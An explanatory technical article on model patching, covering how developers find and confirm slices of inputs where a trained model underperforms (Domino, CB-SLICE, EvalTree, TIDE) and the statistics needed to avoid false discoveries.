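# Model patching: repairing a trained model on the groups of inputs and the complex queries where it fails

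## What model patching is and why average accuracy hides the problem

Model patching means repairing a trained machine-learning model on a known group of inputs where it does badly, without changing its performance on other inputs. For example, an image classifier may miss one kind of tumour, or a language model may write correct database queries except when a question needs three tables at once. Because the model mostly works and people may already depend on it, its owner would rather repair it than build a new one.

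A model learns its behaviour through training, in which an algorithm goes through many examples and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs come close to the right answers. Fine-tuning is a further, usually much shorter round of training that starts from a finished model and uses examples of a particular kind. Because a model can get its training examples right by memorising them, developers test it on held-out data, which they kept out of training. The most common measure is accuracy, the share of held-out examples that the model gets right. Developers often report a single accuracy figure for the whole set, and that figure can be high even when the model gives bad answers to one group of users.

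### An average of 88%

Suppose a system receives 10,000 queries about a company's records. Of these, 9,500 are simple, such as a request for one customer's address. The other 500 are complex, meaning they need several dependent steps, conditions or sources. One example is a request for the customers who bought less this year than last in every region where prices rose.

| Queries | Number | Answered correctly | Accuracy |
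|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 9,500 | 8,550 | 90% |
| Complex | 500 | 250 | 50% |
| All | 10,000 | 8,800 | 88.0% |

The simple queries and the complex ones are two slices. A slice is a set of inputs that share a describable property; papers also call it a subgroup, a group or a subpopulation. *SafeFix* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a slice for images as the set of images that match chosen values on one or more attributes, such as hair colour. Slice accuracy is the model's accuracy on that set. To compute it, a developer needs slice labels, which record which slice each example belongs to, and many datasets don't have them.

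Worst-slice accuracy is the accuracy on the slice where the model does worst, here 50%. It is often called robust accuracy or worst-group accuracy. The performance gap is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst slices, here 40 points. Some writers instead measure the gap between a slice and the overall accuracy, which for the worst slice here is 38 points.

The reason the average hides the gap is plain arithmetic. Overall accuracy is the sum, over all slices, of each slice's share of the inputs times the accuracy on it:

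0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 50% = 88.0%

A slice that makes up 5% of the queries can change average accuracy by at most five points. A system that failed every complex query would still score 85.5%, and one that answered them all correctly would score 90.5%. A team that cared only about the average would gain more by raising accuracy on the simple queries from 90% to 93%, which brings the total to 90.85%, than by fixing every complex query.

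The average also depends on the mix of queries. If complex queries grew to a fifth of the traffic, overall accuracy would drop to 82%, even though the system and its accuracy on each of the two slices would be unchanged.

Xu and colleagues flag a slice as a defect when it is rare and the model's accuracy on it is below the overall figure by more than a chosen margin. In their illustration, 3% of the people in a dataset have red hair, and the model is right on 60% of them against 85% overall. People with yellow hair may be just as rare, but that slice needs no repair if the model handles it well. Raising accuracy on the red-haired slice to 85% would add three quarters of a point to the average, which is easy to mistake for noise. *Slice-based Learning* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) instead defines slices as the subsets that are critical to an application, such as cyclists in front of a self-driving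 car. Accuracy figures don't measure how serious a failure is, so somebody has to judge that separately.

### How large the gap gets

Some measured results are worse than the invented numbers above. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained standard models on three datasets and split the held-out results by group.

| Task | Average accuracy | Worst-slice accuracy |
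|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: is this a waterbird or a landbird? | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA: is this person's hair blond or dark? | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI: does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | 82.5% | 65.7% |

The smallest group in each dataset makes up only about 1% of the training examples. Each dataset also contains a spurious feature, one that correlates with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. In Waterbirds, waterbirds mostly appear against water and landbirds against land, so a model can score well by using the background. In MultiNLI, words such as "never" and "nobody" are disproportionately common in contradictions because of how crowdworkers produced the examples. A model that relies on those words does well on average but badly where the pattern breaks, for example on contradictory sentences with no negation.

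These models reached at least 99.9% accuracy on the training examples, even in their worst group, so the training scores didn't reveal the weakness. Sagawa and colleagues could see it only by using slice labels to split the results on held-out data.

Without those labels, even a held-out test can be "falsely reassuring", as Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) put it in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They examined a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and scored it by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The overall AUC was 0.87, close to the figure in earlier published work. A radiologist who reviewed the model's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors use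 to treat the condition. The team then labelled every positive test case for drains and found an AUC of 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without.

The drain is a spurious feature. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had one, so those cases dominated the overall score. The model did best on these patients, who were already being treated and were usually safe. Relying on the drain is dangerous because the model did worse on patients with an untreated collapsed lung, which can kill.

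A slice can also be weak for reasons other than spurious features. The same researchers looked at a hip-fracture model with an AUC of 0.994. It caught 98.1% of fractures overall, but only 90.0% of the subtle ones and 91.1% of those in the cervical region of the hip, a less common location. The model more likely misses these fractures because they are hard to see or rare in the data, and teaching it to ignore some feature would not obviously help.

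Standard industry leaderboards still rarely publish results by slice, according to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026). *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) finds that overall scores often hide differences between subject areas, demographic groups and users' goals.

### From building models to maintaining them

The term "slice" is a little older than the idea of patching. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) introduced a tool that searches a dataset for interpretable slices where a model underperforms. Chen and colleagues at Stanford then looked at how to raise accuracy on the slices an engineer chooses without making the model worse overall. They observed that many of the obvious methods often improve the model on the chosen slice but make it worse elsewhere.

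The name "model patching" came from the same Stanford group, Christopher Ré's Hazy Research. In February 2020, Goel, Gu and colleagues argued in a post on the group's website, *Automating the Art of Data Augmentation*, that most machine-learning research still works on fixed tasks, while models in use fail as their data change. They proposed patching as a way for the field to move from building models to maintaining them.

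The post's running example was skin cancer. In a widely used collection of skin photographs, coloured bandages appear in about half of the images of benign lesions and in none of the malignant ones, so a classifier can learn to associate bandages with benign lesions. To correct this, experts had been erasing markings from photographs by hand in Photoshop and then retraining the classifier. The post proposed automating this in two stages. First, a generative model learns to move an image from one slice of its class to another, for instance by adding or removing a bandage without changing the lesion. Then the classifier trains again on the original and altered images together.

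The full paper, *Model Patching* (Goel, Gu and colleagues, August 2020), developed the two stages into a method called CAMEL. Goel and colleagues presented it in 2021 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. In their skin-cancer experiment, a high summary score again hid a weakness. The standard classifier used as the baseline had an AUC of 0.92 but recognised only 65.6% of the malignant lesions.

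### Two definitions of a successful patch

Goel and colleagues want a classifier to ignore whatever distinguishes the slices of a class. Picture two photographs of the same lesion, identical except that one shows a bandage. The prediction should be the same for both. In their notation,

Ŷ ⊥ Z | [X]

where Ŷ is the prediction, Z is the slice, and [X] is a set of versions of one example that differ only in their slice. The formula reads: once it is settled which lesion this is, the slice carries no further information about the prediction. They measure success partly by the performance gap, taken within each class.

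This definition assumes that the difference between slices has no bearing on the right answer. That is true of spurious features such as a bandage, so the definition fits them well. It fits the 500 complex queries badly, because the number of steps in a query does affect the right answer, and a system that ignored it would get worse. A question about three tables also has no one-table counterpart with the same answer.

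The gap between two groups can also shrink partly because accuracy falls on the better group. On Waterbirds, patching shrank the gap between landbirds over land and landbirds over water from 23.8 points to 0.4. Accuracy over water rose from 75.1% to 90.4%, but accuracy over land fell from 98.9% to 90.8%. Overall accuracy went up, so the patch succeeded by the paper's own measures, even though the old model was better for anyone who only photographs landbirds over land.

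That fall would be a failure under the second definition. Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, describe the goal as better accuracy on specific tasks "without degrading accuracy on tasks where performance is already adequate". They took the word from software development, where a patch fixes a fault without replacing the whole program. They studied CLIP, an image classifier that accepts any set of categories described in words. Its largest version matched a strong specialised model on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, but classified handwritten digits less accurately than simple logistic regression on the pixels.

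Under this definition, a change must do no harm to count as a patch. That condition matters because, in the set of 10,000 queries, raising accuracy on the complex slice from 50% to 70% gains 100 correct answers, but an accompanying drop from 90% to 88% on the simple slice would lose 190.

Ilharco and colleagues chose a task for patching when a simple classifier, trained for that task on CLIP's own features, beat the general model by more than ten percentage points. Nine tasks qualified, and they chose five others to protect. They then blended the weights of the original and fine-tuned models, using held-out data from both kinds of task to choose the proportions. Accuracy on the nine tasks rose by 15 to 60 points, while ImageNet accuracy fell by less than one. In practice, then, patching "without degrading" other tasks allows a small loss in accuracy, and they list further losses on protected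 tasks as a limitation, especially for smaller models.

Industry now uses the word in much the same sense. Rajbahadur, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Post-Training as Brownfield Maintenance*, describe the standing instruction to teams that maintain a deployed language model as "improve a specific capability without degrading the rest". When the researchers patched such a model to write better code, their release rule required a gain on two programming benchmarks and allowed a loss of at most one point on two mathematics benchmarks. This rule makes the second definition testable, but it checks only mathematics as "the rest", so a patch that met it could still have ruined the model's translations.

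A patch is a change to a trained model, or to the system around it, that is meant to raise performance on a chosen slice, the target slice, and leave performance on other inputs unchanged. The definition includes the system because a language model's wrong answer may come from a search step that gave it the wrong document. Only a test can show whether a patch did both, and that test includes a count of negative flips, the inputs that the old model got right and the patched one gets wrong. Neighbouring literatures call similar work model editing or debugging. Activation patching is a different technique, in which researchers copy an internal state from one run of a model into another to see which parts drive the output, without repairing the model. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains it for non-experts.

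### The order of the work

To repair a model, a developer first finds a slice where it seems to fail. A low score on a few dozen examples may be due to chance, so the developer checks that the weakness is real before looking for its cause. The cause narrows the choice of repair: retraining, a narrowly targeted change, new training data, or a fix elsewhere in the system. After the repair, the developer tests the target slice on fresh held-out data, checks whether performance has worsened elsewhere, and decides whether to release the patched version or keep the old one.

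## Finding the slices where a model fails

Developers can find candidate slices by using labels the data already has, testing a slice somebody suspects, or running an algorithm that searches the model's errors for a pattern. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) lists tools of all three kinds and accepts any of them as a source of candidates, provided the developer confirms each weakness separately. This confirmation is needed because a search through many slices turns up some that look bad by chance.

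### Slices that already have labels

If the inputs have slice labels, the developer can compute the model's accuracy on each slice. Labels may come from metadata, such as the hospital that took an X-ray, or from the category headings of a benchmark. A short program can also produce some labels, for example by counting the tables in the correct query for a database question.

Labels can also be combined. SliceFinder, a 2018 tool, and the later SliceLine search combinations of features for groups with many errors. Twenty yes-or-no attributes give 760 slices defined by two attributes and 9,120 defined by three, and many of these slices contain too few examples to measure.

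This approach misses weaknesses on groups that nobody labelled, such as collapsed lungs without a chest drain. Labels can also have the wrong level of detail. A benchmark's "geometry" category may average a skill the model has with one it lacks, and whoever chose the categories did so before seeing this model's errors.

### Slices that a person proposes

A person can propose a slice from experience, or after reading some of the model's mistakes, then collect examples of it and measure the model's accuracy on them. CheckList and AdaTest help people organise and extend such tests. The radiologist who noticed the missing chest drains worked this way, and so would a database administrator who suspects that a system fails on questions comparing two years.

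Finding slices by hand can take a long time. For *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) needed a set of known slices for models that find and outline objects in images. Three vision researchers studied the pooled errors of five models and described 42 slices. Annotators then spent 1,500 person-hours matching the errors to these descriptions and correcting the object outlines.

Zhang and colleagues' method uses other models for much of this work. A language model generates conditions that might make the task hard, such as a bicycle lying on the ground, and derives more from captions of sampled images. A vision-language model, which accepts images and text, scores how well each object fits each condition from 0 to 1. The method keeps a condition if errors become more frequent as the score rises. By default, it requires a steep enough rise in only one stretch of the ranked objects, which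 is a lenient test.

People and language models both tend to propose slices they already find plausible. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Domino* that manual inspection is also slow and prone to confirmation bias. Someone who suspects that the system fails on the three-table questions will read those failures first and may never notice that it also mishandles negation.

An algorithm can reduce the number of errors a person has to read. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) use an algorithm to select errors that probably belong together, and a person then checks whether they share a pattern. On several slices of toxic comments, this gave competitive accuracy with only 2–10% of the slice labels.

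### The slice discovery problem

An algorithm can also look for slices that nobody has labelled or suspected. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, give a formal version of the task. The inputs are a trained model, which stays fixed, and a set of validation examples with their right answers. The output is one or more slicing functions, each of which marks an example as inside the slice (1) or outside it (0). A slice has to satisfy

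E[loss | in the slice] > E[loss] + ε

and be as coherent as possible.

The loss measures how wrong a prediction is, E is its average over the population, and ε is a margin that the developer chooses. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average loss is the error rate. In the earlier set of 10,000 queries, the error rate was 12% overall and 50% on complex queries, so the complex slice qualifies for any margin below 38 percentage points.

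A slice must be coherent, meaning that a person could recognise what its members have in common. Without this requirement, a method could put every wrong answer in one slice, which would have an error rate of 100% but be useless. Coherence is much harder to quantify than the loss, and discovery methods differ mainly in how they try to quantify it.

The validation examples must be ones the model was not trained on. Models such as those of Sagawa and colleagues make almost no errors on their training examples, so the algorithm would have few errors to search there. The developer then needs another held-out set to measure the model's error rate on the slices the algorithm finds, because the algorithm chose those slices for their errors on the validation set.

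A slicing function may use the right answer as well as the input. Such a function works for diagnosis, but a deployed system can't use it to decide which inputs need special handling because it doesn't have the right answer.

### Clustering the errors

Domino, from 2022, is a well-known early method for images and other data without convenient labels. It starts by turning each input into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar inputs get similar lists. For photographs it uses CLIP, which places images and phrases in the same space. Domino then fits a mixture model, which assumes that each example belongs to one of several slices and adjusts those slices until they describe the validation data well. The fit of one example to one slice is

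P(slice) × P(embedding | slice) × P(right answer | slice)^γ × P(prediction | slice)^γ

Domino would group examples by similarity alone if γ were zero. A larger γ gives more weight to the kind of error, so that false alarms, for instance, end up together. Finally, Domino describes each slice by averaging its embeddings, subtracting the average for the slice's most common class, and picking the phrase closest to the result.

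To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases in which they already knew of a weak slice. Some slices were rare in the training data, some broke a spurious correlation, and some had many wrong labels. The researchers measured precision at 10, which takes the ten examples that a method assigns most confidently to a discovered slice and gives the share that belong to the known one. Domino identified 36% of the known slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and gave the exact name in 35% of cases. It missed nearly two thirds of the known slices, and the researchers warn that such tools can give a false sense of security.

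Scoring a method against known slices also gives it no credit for finding an unrecorded group on which the trained model is weak. Eyuboglu and colleagues partly dealt with this by adding simulated models whose errors outside the known slices were random.

### Manifold compactness

Yu and colleagues measure a slice's coherence without using slice labels. They link each example to its nearest neighbours in the embedding space. A slice's manifold compactness is the average number of links from each member to other members of the slice. If every example has ten links, a slice whose members link almost only to one another scores close to 10, and a slice scattered across the data scores close to 0.

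Their algorithm then searches for high loss and high compactness together. It gives each example i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises

Σ wᵢ · lossᵢ + λ Σ wᵢ · wⱼ · qᵢⱼ

where qᵢⱼ is 1 if j is among the nearest neighbours of i and 0 otherwise. The weights may add up to no more than a chosen fraction of the dataset, and the examples with the highest weights form the slice. With λ at zero, the algorithm would just collect the worst errors. To find another slice, the developer removes the first one and runs the search again.

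On 886 public test cases from the Domino benchmark, this method had a precision at 10 of 47% for spurious correlations, 61% for rare slices and 61% for wrong labels, compared with 36%, 53% and 52% for the Domino method. It also scored better on compactness, but that is weaker evidence because it maximises compactness.

The difference is easier to see on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. A hair-colour classifier got 76.4% of the blond people right, but both algorithms found a slice of them on which it got only about 34% right. The sampled faces from the compact slice were all men, which immediately suggests a spurious link between blond hair and women. Domino's slice was just over half men, so a person looking at it could easily miss the pattern.

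The method also works on text, though it doesn't identify what the examples in a slice have in common. On a set of online comments, a classifier recognised 61.2% of the toxic comments overall but only 25.2% of the toxic comments in the slice the method found. To describe the slice, Yu and colleagues gave ChatGPT ten comments from it and ten from the toxic comments in general, asked for the main difference, and checked the answer by reading the comments. Most comments in the slice expressed a positive attitude towards minority groups.

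### CB-SLICE: clustering by mistaken concepts

Embeddings from a separate model show which inputs look alike, but that similarity may not be why the classifier failed on them. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts concepts that people understand, such as the size of a bird, and then predicts the class from those concepts alone.

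CB-SLICE takes the validation examples that the model got wrong. For each concept, it changes the predicted value to "present" or "absent" and measures how much the predicted class shifts. It keeps the concepts with the largest effects and clusters the errors by the model's predictions for those concepts. Extra terms in the clustering objective favour clusters whose examples share both true and predicted concepts. It describes each cluster by listing the concepts whose change would most affect whether an example belongs to it.

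Konforti and colleagues scored it by precision at 10 and also by the share of the whole discovered slice that belongs to the matching known slice. These are their results when they trained both parts of the concept bottleneck model together:

| Dataset | Precision at 10, CB-SLICE | Precision at 10, Domino | Share of whole slice, CB-SLICE | Share of whole slice, Domino |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
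| CelebA (predicting sex) | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| MNIST-Sum (adding two digits) | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

Judging a slice by its top ten examples can make a poor slice look good. On Waterbirds, about six of Domino's top ten images belonged to the known slice, but only a quarter of all the images in Domino's slice did. A developer who retrained on all of them would mostly be using the wrong images. Measuring the whole slice is also biased, because it favours small, tight clusters that may cover only part of the weakness.

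The concepts can correct an obvious guess about why a model fails. In one Waterbirds cluster, the model mistook landbirds on water for waterbirds. It had also wrongly predicted "medium size" for them, a concept that belongs to waterbirds in about 94% of cases. The background alone doesn't explain these errors, because the model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly overall.

CB-SLICE needs concept labels, which for Waterbirds covered 112 concepts for parts of the bird, plus the background. It also needs a concept bottleneck model, which a team would have to train or build on top of its existing network. Because CB-SLICE clusters only errors, every cluster has an accuracy of zero. To measure how weak the model is on a slice, the developer first has to use the cluster's description to define a slice that includes correct answers too.

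None of these methods is reliable on harder slices. On the object detection slices among the 42 expert slices described above, GH-ESD achieved a precision at 10 of 0.73, and the best competing method achieved 0.63.

### EvalTree: a tree of capabilities for language models

A language-model benchmark may contain thousands of questions that look alike but test different skills. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the questions into a hierarchy of skills and measures the model's performance at every level. For example, on the MATH benchmark of mathematics problems, OpenAI's small 2024 model GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of the questions about combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those that used trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships.

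EvalTree builds the tree in four steps:

1. A language model reads each question with its correct solution and writes a phrase for the capability that the question tests. Its instructions tell it to leave out the specifics, so two problems about trains should get similar phrases only if they need similar mathematics.
2. An embedding model turns each phrase into a list of numbers.
3. A clustering algorithm called K-means divides the questions into groups with similar embeddings. EvalTree tries every number of groups from 2 to 10 and keeps the division with the best silhouette score, which is high when items lie much closer to their own group than to the next one. It then divides each group again in the same way, and stops where no division gets a positive score.
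4. Starting from the individual questions, a language model writes a description of each group that summarises the groups below it.

Each group is a node of the tree, from the root, which contains the whole benchmark, down to single questions. Building the tree doesn't use the tested model's answers, so a team can use the same tree for several models, or for one model before and after a patch, and only has to recompute the accuracy at each node.

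### The test at each node

A node with five questions can easily have a low accuracy by luck. EvalTree therefore asks whether the accuracy is significantly below a threshold τ that the developer picks. If the model's true accuracy on a node were exactly τ, the probability of getting k or fewer of n questions right would be

P = Σ C(n, i) · τ^i · (1 − τ)^(n − i), summed over i from 0 to k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions out of n. A node passes this binomial test, meaning that it counts as weak, if P is below 0.05. With a threshold of 60%, a node of 50 questions passes with 23 right answers (P = 0.03) but not with 24 (P = 0.06). A node of ten questions passes only if the model gets two or fewer right. Small weak slices are therefore easy to miss.

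EvalTree works down from the root and reports a node if the node has at least five questions, passes the test, and has no child with 20 or more questions that fails the test. The condition on the children keeps the report specific. Suppose a model is weak on algebra overall because it does badly on abstract algebra, but its basic arithmetic is fine. Reporting "algebra" would lead the developer to look for the wrong data, so EvalTree moves down and tests abstract algebra separately. Once it reports a node, it skips everything below, so the reported slices don't overlap.

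Zeng and colleagues test each node at the 5% level without correcting for the number of nodes. They leave it to the developer to account for this by choosing a stricter threshold.

The accuracy at a node shows where the errors are concentrated, but not what went wrong in the answers. A low score in trigonometric geometry could come from choosing the wrong equation, making arithmetic mistakes or leaving out the units. *CRAFT* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gets closer to the cause by clustering grading criteria instead of whole questions, so the developer can see which kinds of criterion the model keeps failing. Each criterion states one thing that a good answer must do, and a question can have many of them. The paper's finance and legal data had 1,161 prompts but 20,443 prompt-criterion pairs. Where the data already had category labels, Gupta and colleagues used them as the top levels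 of the tree and clustered only below them.

### How EvalTree compares with TextDiff and QualEval

Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with two methods that produce a flat list of weaknesses. TextDiff gives a language model 50 questions that the tested model failed and 50 that it answered correctly, and has it propose 20 possible weaknesses. It then finds the questions that match each weakness and keeps the weaknesses with the lowest accuracy. QualEval has a language model condense the whole benchmark into 20 capabilities, assigns each question to two of them, and reports the capabilities with the lowest accuracy.

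TextDiff listed matrices and determinants among ten weaknesses in real results for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. But the model got 60% of the held-out questions on that topic right, compared with 48.7% on the test set as a whole, so the topic wasn't a weakness.

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's weaknesses, so the researchers also simulated a model whose weaknesses they knew. They wrote ten weaknesses for MATH and gave the model a 70% chance of correctly answering a question that touched none of them. In one version, each weakness that a question touched multiplied that chance by 0.2, so one weakness lowered it to 14%. They then measured precision, the share of questions under the reported weaknesses that touched one of the ten, and recall, the share of questions under the ten that the report covered. F1 combines the two.

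| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Language-model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvalTree | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 1 |
| TextDiff | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.64 | about 20 |
| QualEval | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.52 | about 8 |

The accuracy figures are for reports of about ten weaknesses, and the costs are for finding 20, relative to EvalTree's cost. QualEval covered almost everything because its descriptions were broad. For example, one true weakness was using Vieta's formulas, which relate a polynomial's coefficients to its roots. EvalTree's description named those formulas, while QualEval's was "Solving linear, polynomial, and quadratic equations, including factoring and roots", which includes the weakness but also much that the model could do.

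EvalTree needs fewer language-model calls than TextDiff because it makes one call per question and one per group, however many weaknesses it reports. TextDiff compares every question with every suspected weakness, which takes about 80,000 calls for 4,000 questions and 20 suspected weaknesses.

The comparison has some limits. The team that made EvalTree also designed the tests and had to write its own version of QualEval because the original code was unavailable. Real errors are also less regular than the simulated ones, which depended only on the ten described skills.

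### Do the weak nodes stay weak?

Zeng and colleagues checked their nodes on held-out questions by sending each question down the tree to the closest group. Accuracy on questions that landed in weak nodes generally stayed below the threshold. In *TIDE*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test on newer models, checking whether the nodes keep their order, from worst to least bad, on held-out questions. They measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the order stays the same and around 0 if the new order is unrelated.

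On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, EvalTree's correlations were 0.10, 0.21, 0.35 and 0.80 for four models. The correlation couldn't be calculated for a fifth model because no held-out question matched any of the weak nodes. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the correlations ranged from −0.87 to 0.42. If a tree has only a few weak nodes, swapping the order of two of them changes the correlation a lot. Still, the node at the bottom of EvalTree's list may not be the one that most needs repair.

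Chen and colleagues propose an alternative, TIDE, which uses the tested models' results to build the tree. At each node, a language model suggests several ways to divide the questions without seeing any model's answers. TIDE then favours the division that makes each model's scores more uniform within groups and brings out differences between models, and it penalises very uneven group sizes. Its correlations were between 0.80 and 0.94 on MMLU-Pro and at least 0.90 on BBH. When the researchers picked among the same suggestions at random, the order remained stable, but the weak groups were only 1.5 points below average instead of 13.6. TIDE needs repeated language-model calls at every node, and Chen and colleagues have tested it only on single-turn English benchmarks with automatic scoring.

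### Free-text queries

Real users' queries are harder to sort than benchmark questions, because one message may contain a request, pasted data and formatting instructions. EvalTree can process these queries, but its group descriptions get vague because a language model writes each one to cover everything in the groups below it in the tree. Much of a description may therefore not apply to a particular query.

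*COMPREHEND* (Balakrishnan, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) builds the tree from the bottom instead. The method pairs the most similar queries, and a language model writes the most specific request that is true of both. It then pairs those shared requests in the same way, and repeats this until it reaches a single root. The method was tested on 256 queries from WildBench, a collection of real and complicated user requests. A grading model judged that, on average, 41.7% of a group's description applied to queries in that group, compared with 22.6% for EvalTree. The descriptions also kept more of the important information in the queries, 39.1% against 16.3%. But more than half of a typical description still didn't apply to a given query, so someone should read the queries before naming a slice after the description.

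Free-text answers also can't simply be marked right or wrong, so EvalTree can instead use a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the tested model's answer to another model's. A language model judges each pair twice, once with the answers in each order, and the binomial test counts these as two results. Two verdicts on the same pair are hardly independent, so the test tends to overstate how certain a weakness is.

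A model may also appear to fail on a slice because the judges are wrong. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, EvalTree found a group of sensitive requests on which GPT-4 ranked well below much weaker models. Many of the requests asked for toxic content. When one answer was toxic and the other wasn't, voters chose the toxic one 87% of the time in this group, compared with 51% across the site. Patching GPT-4 to rank higher on this group would have meant training it to stop refusing such requests.

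### Choosing a method

A team with slice labels should start by computing accuracy for each label, because this takes little compute and every slice already has a name. *FailureScope* (2026) suggests that about 50 tasks, chosen by category from an existing taxonomy, can profile a new model's weaknesses. With ten categories, that is five tasks each, which is enough to decide where to look but too few to conclude that a category is weak.

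If there are no labels, someone who knows the subject should first read a sample of the errors. For images, the manifold compactness method is a reasonable next step because it needs only embeddings and losses, and it also works for tasks other than classification. CB-SLICE is worth the extra effort where good concept labels exist. For language-model questions with checkable answers, EvalTree is the cheaper place to start. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025), which repeated EvalTree's MATH set-up on five models, reports that the tool runs from the command line and saves the tree and the weaknesses as files. If results from several models are available and the budget allows, the weak groups TIDE finds are more likely to keep their order on new questions.

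For free-text queries, COMPREHEND gives more specific groups than EvalTree. But a team that can write grading criteria is better off clustering those, as CRAFT does. For a hard database question, separate criteria can show whether the system chose the wrong table or left out a date condition, and these mistakes probably need different repairs.

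## Checking that the weakness is real and finding its cause

A slice that scores badly in a search may be no harder for the model than any other. When a developer compares many slices and picks the worst, the choice depends partly on luck, so a patch that does nothing can seem to work. The developer therefore first measures the slice again on new data. If the weakness remains, the developer then looks for its cause, because extra training won't help if, for example, the scoring program rejects correct answers.

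### The worst of 20 equal slices

Suppose a test set has 20 slices of 50 questions each, and the model's true accuracy is 80% on all of them. True accuracy means the share it would get right given an unlimited supply of such questions. With only 50 questions, the score on a slice varies by luck, with a standard deviation of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.057

or 5.7 percentage points. Most slices will score between about 74% and 86%, but the lowest of 20 will usually fall outside that range. To find its expected score, let G(j) be the probability that one slice has j errors or fewer. All 20 slices have j errors or fewer with probability G(j)²⁰, so the expected number of errors in the worst slice is

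Σ [1 − G(j)²⁰], summed over j from 0 to 49

This comes to 15.5 errors out of 50, a score of 69%.

Now suppose the developer patches that slice and tests the patched model on 50 fresh questions. If the patch changed nothing, the expected score is still 80%, so the patch appears to have gained 11 points. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It also affects the best of the 20 slices, which should score about 90% at first and then drop about 10 points on fresh questions, as if the patch had damaged it.

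Reusing the same questions doesn't avoid this if the model's answers vary between runs. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested an unchanged copy of Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, alongside the versions they had trained. The unchanged model had failed all 128 attempts at each of 25 competition problems. When they ran it again, it solved 7 of them, each only once in 128 attempts. Requiring two correct answers to count a gain would have removed all seven. But over 110 comparisons of the unchanged model with itself, 5.8% of the unsolved problems still counted as gains under that rule. A developer who uses an unchanged model as a control should therefore run it several times.

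Real changes can occur alongside regression to the mean. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compares models within the Llama and Qwen families. Questions with low starting accuracy mostly improved and those with high starting accuracy mostly got worse, as expected from regression to the mean. But Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and better at law, while Qwen 3 did the opposite. Regression to the mean alone would not produce different patterns by subject in the two families.

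### Confirming a slice on separate data

The simplest remedy is to search for weak slices in one part of the held-out data and measure them in another. In the example, the worst slice would score about 80% on the second part, and the developer would drop it. This works only if the developer finalizes the slice's definition before looking at the second part.

If data is scarce, the two halves can swap roles. *Forty Questions* (2026) does this for a different task, choosing the questions that best identify which language model is answering. The researchers chose questions on half of each model's samples, scored them on the other half, then swapped the halves and averaged the results. Sets of ten chosen questions beat random sets of ten by 14 points, but only four of the first ten questions were the same for both halves. A slice search can likewise be useful overall even when many of the slices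 it picks depend on the sample.

Writing new test items is better still. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) started with nine pairs of problems, added 21, and ran its main tests only on the added pairs. The researchers had specified these four tests in advance and corrected for multiple comparisons.

That correction matters whenever a developer tests several slices. EvalTree applies a binomial test at each node. With a threshold of 80%, a slice of 50 questions counts as weak if the model gets 34 or fewer right. If the model's true accuracy on the slice is 80%, it will score that low by luck 3.1% of the time. With 20 such slices, the chance that at least one fails by luck is 47%.

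The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each test uses a 0.25% level, so a slice of 50 examples counts as weak only if the model gets 30 or fewer right. This lowers the chance of any false alarm to below 2%, but the test also misses more real weaknesses. If the model's true accuracy on a slice is 65%, the uncorrected test detects the weakness 72% of the time and the corrected test only 27%.

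Holm's method, which the engineering study used, is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. One can also control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the slices reported. This works well when somebody will check the reported slices anyway. Xu and colleagues used it with a baseline pooled from 11 runs of the unchanged model, and found no gains when they tested held-out runs of that model.

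Fresh data makes much of this unnecessary. A developer who picks one suspected weakness from the search and collects 200 new questions to check it has only one test to run. If the true accuracy on such questions is 65%, that test will detect the weakness more than 99% of the time.

### Intervals for small slices

A test gives a yes or no, while a confidence interval also shows how large the weakness could be. The usual 95% interval for an accuracy p measured on n questions is

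p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The usual formula for a confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. The approximation is poor on a small slice. If the model gets every question right, for example, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the true accuracy were certainly 100%.

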